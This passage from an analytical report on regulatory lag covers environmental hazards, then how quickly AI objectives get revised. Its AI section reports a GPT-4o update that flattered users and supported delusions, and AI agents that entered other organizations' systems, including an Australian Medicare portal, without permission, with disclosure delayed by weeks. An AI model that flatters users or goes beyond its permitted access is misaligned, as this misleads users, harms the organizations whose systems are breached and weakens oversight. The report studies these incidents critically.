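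Unlike an experienced regulator, the policymakers in the model never wonder why all of the propagandist's results point the same way. The strategy also works best when the real effect is small compared with chance variation. It could plausibly hide a difference of a few IQ points between groups of children, but hardly the asbestosis that affected two-thirds of long-serving factory workers. That may be why asbestos executives tried to keep the disease out of print.

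### A catalogue of tactics

*The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) lists 28 tactics from five cases: the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the pesticide maker Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute, an American think tank that disputed climate science. All five attacked the design of unwelcome studies, recruited reputable supporters, misrepresented data, used exaggerated language and sought influence over government. Other tactics, such as attacking scientists personally, were less common. *The Case of Deborah Rice* (Needleman, 2008) argues that the EPA had little scientific reason to remove a respected toxicologist as chair of its panel on a brominated flame retardant.

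Goldberg and Vandenberg infer that the five shared tactics are the most effective, but companies may all use a tactic because it is cheap or familiar. They also chose cases that were well known for deception, so their list doesn't show how often honest companies do some of the same things. They acknowledge that some tactics have legitimate uses. Attacking a study's design, for example, is also a normal part of science.

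### How much of the delay doubt explains

If organized doubt were the main cause of regulatory lag, hazards without it should have short lags. Many don't.

| Delay | Organized effort to dispute or hide the evidence? | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in Britain, from Deane's report to the factory survey | None documented | 32 |
| Triclocarban, before chemists noticed it as a pollutant | None documented | Almost 50 |
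| PCBs in old equipment, since the Stockholm Convention took effect | Little dispute about the harm | 22 so far |
| CFCs in richer countries | Yes | 22 |
| Leaded gasoline in American cars | Yes | 71 |

These cases are too few and too different to give an average effect. The comparison is also biased, because companies fight hardest for valuable products, which are often the hardest to replace. A long delay after a campaign may therefore be due to lock-in rather than the campaign. But the table shows that long delays can occur without organized doubt, and that governments can act fairly quickly in spite of it.

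Comparing countries that had the same evidence helps show whether manufactured doubt caused delay. By 1934, nine countries and the Australian state of Queensland had banned or restricted leaded paint on the basis of the existing medical literature, according to *Round and Round It Goes*. The United States did not ban it for household use until 1978. The lead industry dominated American research for most of that time, which is consistent with manufactured doubt causing the delay. But the federal government also had little power to act at first. When the Surgeon General opened the 1925 conference on leaded gasoline, he said that no federal law would let his agency control the lead additive even if it proved harmful.

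Leaded gasoline is probably the best evidence that an industry's influence can delay regulation by decades, but that influence can't account for all 71 years. The last 23 came after the EPA's health rule and were largely due to old cars and refineries, and some of the first 48 would have passed anyway. Needleman (1990), in *What can the study of lead teach us about other toxicants?*, credits newer tools for measuring children's abilities with speeding up the recognition of harm at low doses. But independent long-term research could have begun in 1926, when a government committee asked for it.

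Scientists also disagree honestly. Between 2016 and 2018, four government bodies set health guidelines for PFOA in blood.

| Body | Main evidence | Guideline, nanograms per milliliter of blood serum |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch public health institute | Animal studies | 89 |
| US EPA | Animal studies | 30 |
| European Food Safety Authority | Studies of people | 9 |
| German environment agency | Studies of people | 2 |

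*Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely* (Chartres, Sass and colleagues, 2022) reports that the agencies did not fully document why they had preferred animal or human studies. The highest guideline, the Dutch one, is more than 40 times the lowest, and a company that wanted to delay a strict limit could quote it accurately. Mandrioli and Silbergeld call toxicology "its own worst enemy" because of its weak study designs and vague methods for weighing evidence. They point out that evidence on the hazards of styrene and formaldehyde, two major industrial chemicals, was public for decades while experts continued to disagree.

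Assigning each cause a percentage of the delay makes little sense, because doubt depends on the other causes. Latency creates real uncertainty for companies to exploit. Lock-in makes delay more profitable and gives customers a reason to believe reassuring claims. Where authority is divided, as in New Zealand, no official has the duty to settle a dispute. The burden of proof matters most, because manufactured doubt delays correction only where critics have to prove harm before anyone acts. Each new uncertainty kept leaded gasoline on sale under Kehoe's rule but would have kept it off the market under Touart's.

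### Does the "merchants of doubt" account overreach?

Critics of Oreskes and Conway argue that their account overstates the influence of a few people. Smoking was part of everyday life, including for doctors and legislators, and tobacco companies made large political contributions, so regulation might have been slow even without manufactured doubt. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann, who has compared ozone and climate policy, questions the assumption that governments act once scientists agree. The Montreal Protocol supports him, since governments signed it while scientists were still debating the cause of the ozone hole.

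The account may also underestimate people who were wrong in good faith. In *The Polluters*, a review of Ross and Amter's history of early pollution, Howard (2011) finds the book's most interesting figures to be the scientists and engineers who meant well and thought they knew best how to manage pollution. Critics who cast doubt on a finding can also have a point, as did some who questioned Needleman's methods.

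Another weakness is that much of what historians know comes from court cases. *Combining Social Science and Environmental Health Research for Community Engagement* describes how Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner based their histories of lead and vinyl on huge numbers of litigation documents, which they later put online. Companies that nobody sued have left no comparable record, so historians can't tell how common manufactured doubt was.

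Defenders reply that tobacco companies had no reason to pay for such a campaign for decades unless they expected it to work. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major American tobacco companies had defrauded the public about the dangers of smoking. Weatherall and colleagues accept that the delay may have had several sufficient causes and that a model can't prove what happened. They argue that their simulations isolate the effect of propaganda, which historians can't do, and that the model and the documents together give strong reason to think propaganda contributed to the delay.

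The reply is convincing about tobacco and fairly strong about lead, but weaker as a general explanation of regulatory lag. The longest delays often included decades when nobody was looking for the harm, or when people acknowledged the harm but had no affordable replacement. Independent funding for large studies would probably have exposed the danger of leaded gasoline sooner, but it would do little to remove PCBs from old transformers, since almost nobody disputes that PCBs are harmful.

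## Which harms could be reversed

Many countries have banned or restricted leaded gasoline, asbestos, DDT, PCBs, CFCs and a few PFAS, and researchers have measured the effects. The ozone layer, birds of prey and children's average blood lead are recovering. PCBs in whales, PFAS in water and lead in soil are declining slowly, if at all. People who lost IQ points to lead or developed mesothelioma from asbestos will not recover.

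### How quickly a stock drains

Part of the difference comes from how long each substance lasts. If half of a substance disappears every h years, the fraction left t years after the inputs stop is

(1/2)^(t/h).

A stock with a half-life of 10 years is still at half its peak after 10 years and a quarter after 20, and it takes 66 years to fall to 1%.

| Stock | Half-life | Time to fall to a quarter | Time to fall to 1% |
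|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in blood | About 1 month | 2 months | 7 months |
| PFOA in blood | 2.7 years | 5 years | 18 years |
| The example | 10 years | 20 years | 66 years |
| DDT in temperate soil | Up to 15 years | 30 years | 100 years |
| CFC-12, a common refrigerant, in the air | About 70 years | 140 years | 465 years |

Each time the stock of a substance doubles before a ban, recovery to any given level takes one more half-life. This delay hardly matters if the half-life is a month, but for CFC-12 it is 70 years.

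The formula assumes that inputs stop completely. Suppose industry releases 100 tons a year of a substance with a 10-year half-life, and the stock levels off at about 1,440 tons. If all releases end, 360 tons remain after 20 years. If old equipment keeps leaking 10 tons a year, about 470 tons remain after 20 years, and the stock never falls below 144 tons.

### The ozone layer

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme assess the ozone layer every four years. According to the 2022 assessment, cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

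More recent estimates put the Antarctic recovery slightly later. When NASA and NOAA reported on the 2025 ozone hole, they expected recovery in the late 2060s (IT-Online, *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992*, 2025). A year later, researchers estimated that it would happen in the 2070s (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

The clearest evidence of recovery is the decline in ozone-destroying chemicals. Since about 2000, their concentration in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole. If it kept falling at the same rate, it would reach that level in about 2075.

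The size of the hole is a much noisier measure. In 2025 it averaged 18.7 million square kilometers at the height of the season, the fifth-smallest area since 1992. In 2026 it covered about 25 million, the seventh-largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the Montreal Protocol, attributes the 2026 hole's size mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica.

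Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 2.6–5.2 million square kilometers larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their peak concentration. The 2025 and 2026 holes differed by about 6 million square kilometers. One year's weather can therefore affect the hole's size more than a quarter century of declining chemical concentrations, and WMO's *Ozone and UV Bulletin* (2025) cautions that such fluctuations can mask the long-term trend.

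Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, but old building insulation and landfills still release them. The Montreal Protocol also exempts feedstocks, chemicals that factories use up in making other products, on the assumption that little escapes. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that rising feedstock emissions and space debris could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. In November 2026, member countries discussed building more monitoring stations but could not agree on how to operate them.

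A recovering ozone layer doesn't guarantee less ultraviolet light at ground level. *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando* (2026) reports that ozone over the northern midlatitudes is still 2% below its average for 1964–1980. Annual ultraviolet doses in parts of Europe have risen by up to 20% since 1995, and thinner cloud cover accounts for about four-fifths of the increase.

Skin cancer rates also take decades to respond to changes in ozone. In 1996 Harry Slaper and colleagues modeled the effects of the Montreal Protocol as members had tightened it by 1992. They expected ozone to reach its lowest point around 2000 and the extra skin cancers to peak about 60 years later, when they would add almost 10% to the normal rate. Changes in sunbathing and screening could easily hide an increase of that size, but the delay follows from how slowly these cancers develop.

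### Birds of prey and average blood lead

Peregrine falcon numbers recovered after the use of DDT and similar pesticides ended. The birds return to the same cliffs to breed, so biologists can compare counts over decades. In the early 1960s Britain had fewer than half its prewar number of pairs, but a 2014 survey found about 1,770, roughly twice the prewar number. Known pairs in the United States and Canada rose from 324 in 1975 to at least 1,650 in 1999, when the American government took the peregrine off its endangered list. Legal protection from shooting and egg collecting also contributed to the increase.

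Bald eagles did even better. Observers knew of 417 nesting pairs in the 48 contiguous states in 1963, and the government estimated more than 71,000 in 2019. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later one comes from aerial surveys and a statistical model that accounts for nests nobody saw.

Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci are more cautious. They describe ecological recovery as partial, uncertain or not yet observable across their four case histories, one of which covers pesticides and birds. Peregrine counts justify more optimism, but some damage remains. The original breeding population in the eastern United States was gone by the mid-1960s, and the birds there now descend largely from captive-bred falcons that conservationists released, which came from several subspecies, some from other continents. Knud Falk and colleagues reported in 2018 that peregrine eggshells in South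 Greenland had gone from about 14% thinner than normal to about 5% thinner over 45 years. They did not expect normal shells until 2034.

Blood lead fell faster. In American health surveys, which test a representative sample of the population, the average among children aged one to five fell from 15.2 micrograms per 100 milliliters of blood in 1976–1980 to 0.83 in 2011–2016, a reduction of about 95%. Manufacturers also removed lead from food cans and house paint during these years, so gasoline accounts for only part of the decline.

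The average could fall this quickly because blood clears lead within months, although bone stores it and releases it for decades. The recovery is incomplete compared with the preindustrial baseline that Patterson argued for. In 1992 Russell Flegal and Donald Smith estimated that preindustrial people had about 0.016 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, a fiftieth of the recent average for American children.

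### PCBs in whales

Scientists track PCBs in marine mammals by testing the blubber of animals that wash ashore. Paul Jepson and colleagues reported in 2016 that concentrations in British harbor porpoises fell until about 1998 and then leveled off. Concentrations of a persistent chemical follow this pattern when old equipment and landfills keep leaking it into the environment.

Killer whales carry some of the highest concentrations of PCBs because they feed at the top of long food chains and live for decades. Mothers also pass much of their load to their calves in milk, so each generation starts life with some of the previous generation's PCBs. In 2016 a female called Lulu washed up dead in Scotland with 957 milligrams of PCBs per kilogram of fat. Estimates of the level at which PCBs start to harm marine mammals range from 9 to 41 milligrams per kilogram. It would take about four and a half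 half-lives for a concentration of 957 to fall to 41.

Lulu was at least 20 years old and had apparently never given birth. Observers had recorded no calves in her group in more than two decades of monitoring. Removing every PCB from the sea would not bring the group back if it has no females left that can breed.

In 2018 Jean-Pierre Desforges and colleagues forecast how PCBs would affect killer whales worldwide. They collected measurements from 351 animals, estimated how PCBs affect calf survival and immunity, and simulated each population for 100 years. In the simulations, PCBs threatened the long-term survival of more than half of the populations, and those around Britain, Brazil and Japan tended toward collapse.

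These forecasts are uncertain because nobody can give whales controlled doses of PCBs, so the estimated effects come partly from other species. The forecast of collapse for the mammal-eating killer whales of the northeastern Pacific already looks too pessimistic, because their numbers have been growing. Their main prey, seals and sea lions, has become more plentiful, which may be outweighing the harm from PCBs for now.

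### PFAS in blood and water

People's bodies clear the older PFAS once exposure ends. Ronneby, the Swedish town with contaminated water, received a clean supply at the end of 2013. Ying Li and colleagues then took repeated blood samples from 106 residents and found a half-life of 2.7 years for PFOA, 3.4 for PFOS and 5.3 for PFHxS. In the United States, the average PFOS level in blood fell by more than 85% between 1999–2000 and 2017–2018, after 3M stopped making the chemical.

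Water shows much less sign of recovery. In 2022 Ian Cousins and colleagues reported that PFOA levels even in rain on the Tibetan Plateau exceeded that year's interim EPA health advisory. The rain typically contains about 0.055 parts per trillion, roughly a seventieth of the binding limit of 4, so the comparison with the advisory makes it sound more dangerous than the evidence warrants. But PFAS in rain may not decline soon, because sea spray carries old PFAS back into the air and newer refrigerants keep adding TFA.

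Groundwater can hold PFAS for decades because it moves slowly. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024, from well samples and a statistical model, that 71 to 95 million people in the contiguous states rely on groundwater that contains detectable PFAS before treatment. Detectable amounts can be well below the legal limits.

In 2023 Minnesota's pollution agency estimated that PFAS cost $50–1,000 a pound to buy and $2.7–18 million a pound to remove from municipal wastewater and destroy. In 2025 the Forever Lobbying Project, a group of journalists and scientists, estimated that cleaning up the best-known PFAS in Europe would cost about €95 billion over 20 years if emissions stopped. It put the cost at about €2 trillion for a wider range of PFAS, including TFA, if emissions continued. Most of the difference comes from which chemicals are removed and whether emissions continue.

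### Lead in soil

Lead is an element, so it never breaks down. It leaves topsoil only when wind or water carries it away, or when people dig it up or cover it with clean soil. The European Environment Agency reports that many urban areas have chronically high lead levels, and that wind blows old lead back into the air. The agency recommends resurfacing playgrounds. In 2021 researchers compared lead isotopes, which differ between ores, and estimated that up to 40% of the lead in London's air came from gasoline burned decades earlier.

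Lead levels in New Orleans fell faster than would be expected from soil chemistry alone. Howard Mielke and colleagues found that over about 15 years, median soil lead fell from 99 to 54 milligrams per kilogram and median blood lead in children fell from 3.6 to 1.2 micrograms per 100 milliliters. Hurricane Katrina struck during that period, and the sediment and rebuilding that followed may have buried some contaminated soil. Other cities can bury contaminated soil deliberately, which costs much less than digging it out.

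### How researchers estimate lost IQ

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben, 2022) estimates how many IQ points Americans lost because of lead exposure.

1. Estimate the blood lead that people born in each year had as young children. National surveys supply this from 1976 onward. For earlier years, the researchers inferred it from the amount of leaded gasoline that Americans used, since the two had moved closely together.
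2. Convert blood lead into lost IQ points, using figures that go back to a pooled analysis that Bruce Lanphear and colleagues published in 2005.
3. Multiply by the number of people from each birth year who were alive in 2015.

Americans lost a total of 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, an average of 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost an average of 5.9. More than 170 million Americans had blood lead above 5 micrograms per 100 milliliters in early childhood.

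Lanphear and colleagues combined data on 1,333 children from seven long-term studies and adjusted for differences such as the mother's IQ and the home environment. They found that the first few micrograms of lead do the most damage.

| Rise in blood lead, micrograms per 100 milliliters | IQ points lost | Points lost per microgram |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 | 0.51 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
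| 20 to 30 | 1.1 | 0.11 |

By these figures, a child with 20 micrograms scores 5.8 points lower than an otherwise similar child with 2.4. The evidence that lead lowers scores is much stronger than the evidence for the national total. The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 2.4 to 5.3 points, so uncertainty in this step alone could change the total by more than a third in either direction. The curve is steepest at low doses, where the effects of poverty are hardest to separate from those of lead. Blood tests don't identify where lead came from, so the 824 million points include losses from lead in paint, food and water.

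Later evidence suggests that the loss is permanent. Reuben and colleagues followed 565 people in Dunedin, New Zealand, whose blood had been tested for lead at age 11. At 38, they scored an average of 1.6 IQ points lower for every additional 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in the childhood test. Lead exposure in Dunedin had little to do with family income, so poverty is a less likely explanation than in most American studies.

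Walter Rogan and colleagues tested whether removing lead after exposure helps. They randomly assigned 780 American toddlers with high blood lead to receive either a drug that draws lead out of the body or a placebo. The drug lowered blood lead but didn't restore what the lead had damaged. The treated children scored no better on intelligence tests than those given the placebo, either at the end of the trial or at age seven. The average difference in blood lead between the two groups was small and temporary, so the trial doesn't rule out that another treatment could work.

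### Deaths that continue after a ban

Britain recorded 2,218 deaths from mesothelioma in 2023, 24 years after the asbestos ban, according to 2025 figures from its Health and Safety Executive. Deaths are now declining, from an average of about 2,500 a year between 2012 and 2020. The deaths mostly reflect exposure before 1980, when Britain used far more asbestos.

Forecasts of mesothelioma deaths have been roughly right about the timing but too high. In 1995 Julian Peto and colleagues expected deaths among British men to peak at 2,700–3,300 a year around 2020. The actual peak was closer to 2,100. Asbestos still in British buildings may also cause new cases among builders and electricians, but no one will be able to count them for several decades.

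DDT may have caused lasting harm in people as well. In 2007 Barbara Cohn and colleagues compared DDT levels in women's blood samples from the 1960s with the women's later medical records. Women who were under 14 when DDT came into wide use in 1945 had about five times the risk of breast cancer before age 50 if their DDT levels were high. DDT made no apparent difference for women who were older in 1945. The study included only 129 cancer cases, so this estimate is very uncertain. If the age pattern is real, exposure to DDT during a girl's development was much more harmful than the same exposure in adulthood.

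### What separates the groups

| Harm | How long the cause lasts | What has to recover | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Decades to centuries in the air | A gas that sunlight continually makes | Recovering |
| Fewer peregrines | Decades in soil and food chains | A species with surviving breeders | Recovered in many places |
| High average blood lead | About a month in blood | A level that depends mainly on current exposure | Recovering |
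| PFAS in groundwater | Indefinitely, for many PFAS | A stock that drains slowly | Slow |
| Lead in topsoil | Forever | A stock that only moves or gets buried | Slow |
| Killer whales in western Scotland | Decades | A group without calves | Probably lost |
| Lower IQ from lead | About a month in blood | Brain development in early childhood | Permanent |
| Mesothelioma | Fibers can stay in the lungs for life | A person's health | Permanent |

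Scheringer and colleagues recommend avoiding persistent chemicals wherever possible. They draw on three conditions that Linn Persson and colleagues proposed in 2013 for recognizing chemicals that threaten the whole planet. The chemical has an unknown harmful effect, people discover the effect only after it has become global, and the effect is not readily reversible. CFCs meet all three conditions.

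How long a chemical persists explains the slow cases well, but it doesn't predict which harms are permanent. CFCs last for decades, yet the ozone layer can recover because sunlight keeps making new ozone. Lead leaves the blood within months, but the IQ loss remains because the sensitive period for brain development has passed. Diclofenac, the drug that poisoned Asia's vultures, breaks down quickly and would have ranked near the bottom of these hazards by half-life alone, but the birds are returning slowly because so few survived to breed.

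Damage from a flow of pollution is the easiest to stop, because it ends soon after the exposure does. For example, airborne lead beside busy roads fell as soon as drivers burned less leaded fuel. Damage from an accumulated stock continues until the stock drains. If a correction comes too late for a breeding population or a developing child, a cleaner environment afterward does little to restore what they have lost.

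### Recovery of an average

Average blood lead in American children fell from 15 micrograms per deciliter in the late 1970s to less than 1, mainly because new children grew up with less lead. The decline did not undo the exposure of the earlier children, who are now around 50. The national average loss of 2.6 IQ points will also shrink as the most exposed generations die, even though the people in them will not have regained the points they lost.

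Most people accept this kind of replacement as recovery for peregrines, because they wanted the falcon population back. Few would accept a healthy apprentice who started work after the asbestos ban as a replacement for a person who died of mesothelioma. Whether a harm counts as reversed therefore depends partly on whether people valued the group or its individual members.

Cost-benefit accounts usually work with totals, so they tend to lose the distinction between reversible and irreversible harms. As the European Environment Agency explains, the "cost of inaction" is the benefit that proper controls could still bring. At the time of a lead ban, such an account includes the children the ban will protect but leaves out those lead has already harmed, because no available policy can change their loss.

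Economists estimate the cost of lost IQ from lost earnings. Earlier studies had asked parents how much they would pay to prevent exposure, but few parents understood the danger well enough to give a meaningful figure. Later work estimated that losing one IQ point reduces lifetime income by 2–3%. One calculation, cited by the European Environment Agency, put the damage at €1.50 per gram of lead emitted in towns, which implies that leaded gasoline had cost European countries 4–6% of their national income each year. This figure counts lost ability only as lost earnings, and it may understate even the economic damage because it omits heart disease in adults.

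The result depends heavily on the discount rate. Suppose a five-year-old loses enough IQ points to earn €500 less a year from age 25 to 64.

| Discount rate | Counted cost of the loss at age five |
|---|---|
| 0%, as in one European study of lead | €20,000 |
| 1.4%, the rate behind the figure of €1.50 per gram | About €11,700 |
| 10%, the rate that American economists used for lead | About €800 |

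The child loses the same income in every row. At 10%, a measure that costs €1,000 per child would fail the test even though it would prevent €20,000 in lost earnings.

Compensation goes to the people whom a forward-looking account leaves out. Since 2014 Britain has used a levy on the insurance industry to pay people with mesothelioma who can't trace a liable employer or insurer. A cost-benefit account normally treats such a payment as a transfer, so the patient's gain and the insurers' loss cancel out.

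## How quickly AI objectives have been revised so far

Developers have taken between five days and almost seven years to revise incomplete objectives for AI systems. The lag phases used for chemicals also apply here, but disclosure needs a separate date, because a company that runs a system can learn of a harm long before anyone else does.

### YouTube's two revisions

YouTube's software for suggesting videos at first favored those that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and racy thumbnails. In March 2012 the company began to favor suggestions that kept people watching, and in October it extended the change to search results. YouTube (2012) explained the March change in a September post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, reasoning that people who watch more are happier with what they find.

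Watch time corrected a known fault in counting views, but it did not measure whether a video was true or did its viewers any good. YouTube set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day and reached it in October 2016. Bloomberg reporters later interviewed more than twenty current and recent employees for *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, an investigation published in the Daily Herald. Several described internal warnings that false and inflammatory videos were spreading. YouTube rejected a 2016 proposal by Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at its owner, Google, to stop recommending videos that fell just short of breaking its rules while leaving them on the site.

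YouTube announced nearly the same rule on January 25, 2019 (Tubefilter, 2019), two to three years after Zunger's proposal and almost seven years after the switch to watch time. YouTube expected the rule to affect less than 1% of its content and at first applied it to a very small set of videos in the United States.

YouTube disputes that it put engagement above everything else. A spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the company had added a measure of "social responsibility" to its recommendations in late 2016 and had used viewer satisfaction surveys since 2017. If so, the objective began to change well before 2019, though YouTube would not say how heavily it weighted the new measures.

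The 2019 rule seems to have worked. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reports that by that fall, Americans were spending 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. YouTube produced this figure itself and ran the process for deciding which videos were borderline. The company had only just begun extending the rule to countries where most people don't speak English.

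### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed to favor "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. Internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) show that the company also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and it feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

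Facebook measured success in points, with one for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a significant comment, and applied multipliers for how closely people were connected. Before multipliers, a family photo with 200 likes earned 200 points, while a post that provoked 20 significant angry comments earned 600. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* reports that the ranking software began counting an angry emoji as five likes in 2017.

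| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2018 | Facebook announces the new ranking |
| Summer 2018 | Its surveys find that many users think their feeds have become worse |
| Fall 2018 | The head of the publisher BuzzFeed complains that divisive posts do best |
| April 2019 | Facebook researchers report that a Polish party has shifted from 50% to 80% negative posts because of the change |
| Spring 2020 | Facebook reduces the weight on predicted reshares and comments, but only for civic and health posts |
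| August 2021 | It says it is gradually expanding tests that put less weight on comments and shares of political posts |

Facebook received its first warning within months, but the first partial correction took almost two more years and the wider tests about three. Engineering time can't explain much of this delay. An internal note cited by CNN Business shows that Facebook had built the first version of the ranking in just over a month.

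The decision was slow because Facebook judged the correction by the same proxy that the correction was meant to fix. In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, a Facebook employee, presented Zuckerberg with a proposal to extend the spring change to other kinds of posts. She wrote that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Any effective fix would probably have lowered the MSI (meaningful social interactions) score, since angry comments counted toward it. In the formal model, by contrast, the overseer chooses a new proxy by its effect on what she values.

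Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, and that it had tested several versions of the ranking beforehand. BuzzFeed also had a financial interest in complaining. The documents are better evidence that Facebook's staff saw a problem than that the new ranking made politics angrier overall. According to the documents, some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to suit the ranking, and reweighting comments would not automatically reverse those changes.

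### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI revised a chatbot far more quickly. On April 24, 2025, it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), supported delusions and destructive ideas.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
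| April 24–25 | OpenAI releases the update |
| April 27 | It concludes that the model is misbehaving and changes its standing instructions late that night |
| April 28–29 | It restores the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| April 29 | It publishes a first statement |
| May 2 | It publishes a detailed account |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively explains why the update increased flattery. Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more answers that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor answers that agree with the user. OpenAI thinks this new score and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

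OpenAI missed the problem before release because the tests it required, like the objective, did not measure flattery. The company had tried the model on a small number of users and looked at measures such as thumbs-up ratings, but a model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will do well on a test that counts them. Although some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable numbers.

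OpenAI knew about this omission before the update. Its written principles for its models already discouraged flattery, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The five-day lag starts with the update, and an earlier starting point would make it longer.

OpenAI corrected the model quickly once it recognized the problem. Users could see the flattery in their own conversations, one company controlled every copy of the model, and the old version was still available. After only four days, no business depended on the new version. None of these conditions held for asbestos in 1930. But restoring the old version only undid the latest change. Preventing a repeat required new tests, which OpenAI was still adding to its release process when it published the account.

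### Agents that entered other organizations' systems

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by searching websites and running software. In 2026 several companies disclosed that their agents had entered other organizations' computer systems without permission during training or testing.

Some of these incidents are poor evidence about how long it takes to revise an objective. An objective fails when a system scores well on the measure its designers chose but people are worse off. Containment fails when the barriers around a system don't hold, whatever its goal. Both can happen at once. In June, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The request was harmless, but it presumably included no instruction to stay out of places the agent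 had no permission to enter, and the barriers didn't stop it either. Taking the portal offline ended that access but didn't change what the agent had learned to pursue.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | June 19, Australian time | OpenAI, by August 12 | September 10, to the Australian government |
| Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI software | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, which didn't know whose agents they were; OpenAI traced them to itself on July 20 | July 16, by Hugging Face |
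| Three organizations that Anthropic's models entered | From April | Anthropic | July 30 |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* mentions similar conduct by Google's model Gemini but gives no dates for it.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare incident and another 29 to tell anyone outside the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company found the incident while reviewing earlier tests after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI sent the notice to an email inbox that the agency checked once a day. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agency saw the notice on September 11 and took the portal offline on September 15, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident on September 19.

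In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologizes for both the access and the response. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete.

The 29 days may be fairly typical. Manifold Security has listed 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents caused harm their operators hadn't intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Manifold sells protection against such incidents, so it has an interest in the subject, but the dates come from public reports.

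AI developers have one advantage over factory inspectors, who couldn't sample the dust of thirty years earlier. Companies can keep records of what their agents did and discover incidents later, if someone decides to look. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50,000 terabytes of data for other incidents. Its review covers tests back to November 2025.

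### The EU AI Act

Legislation has taken much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act became law in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Apart from outright bans, the strictest duties cover "high-risk" uses, which include software that helps decide whom to hire and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

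| Duties | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The postponement took effect on July 27, 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), six days before the first group of duties would have applied. The Commission had proposed it largely because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. The first group will now apply more than six and a half years after the AI Act was proposed, and the second more than seven years after.

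This period is measured from a proposal, so it isn't a regulatory lag in the usual sense. The decision lag would also be negative for some of the Act's duties, which are precautionary and address harms that nobody has yet documented.

### Counting lags in doublings

Another way to measure these lags is by how much AI improves during them. METR, an American organization that tests AI models, measures their ability by a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. This roughly 200-fold increase took 35 months and fell entirely between the proposal of the AI Act and the start of its first duties for high-risk systems.

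Estimates of the doubling time for AI time horizons vary. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days since 2019 but 89 days since 2024, and METR later corrected some recent horizons downward by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure that requires the model to succeed 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months.

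The number of doublings is the lag divided by the doubling time. The table below applies two of these rates to the lags already described, as if each had started in 2026.

| Lag | Length | Doublings at one every four months | Doublings at one every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from the update to its removal | 5 days | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Agent incidents, median time to disclosure | 70 days | 0.6 | 0.4 |
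| Medicare portal, from access to shutdown | 88 days | 0.7 | 0.4 |
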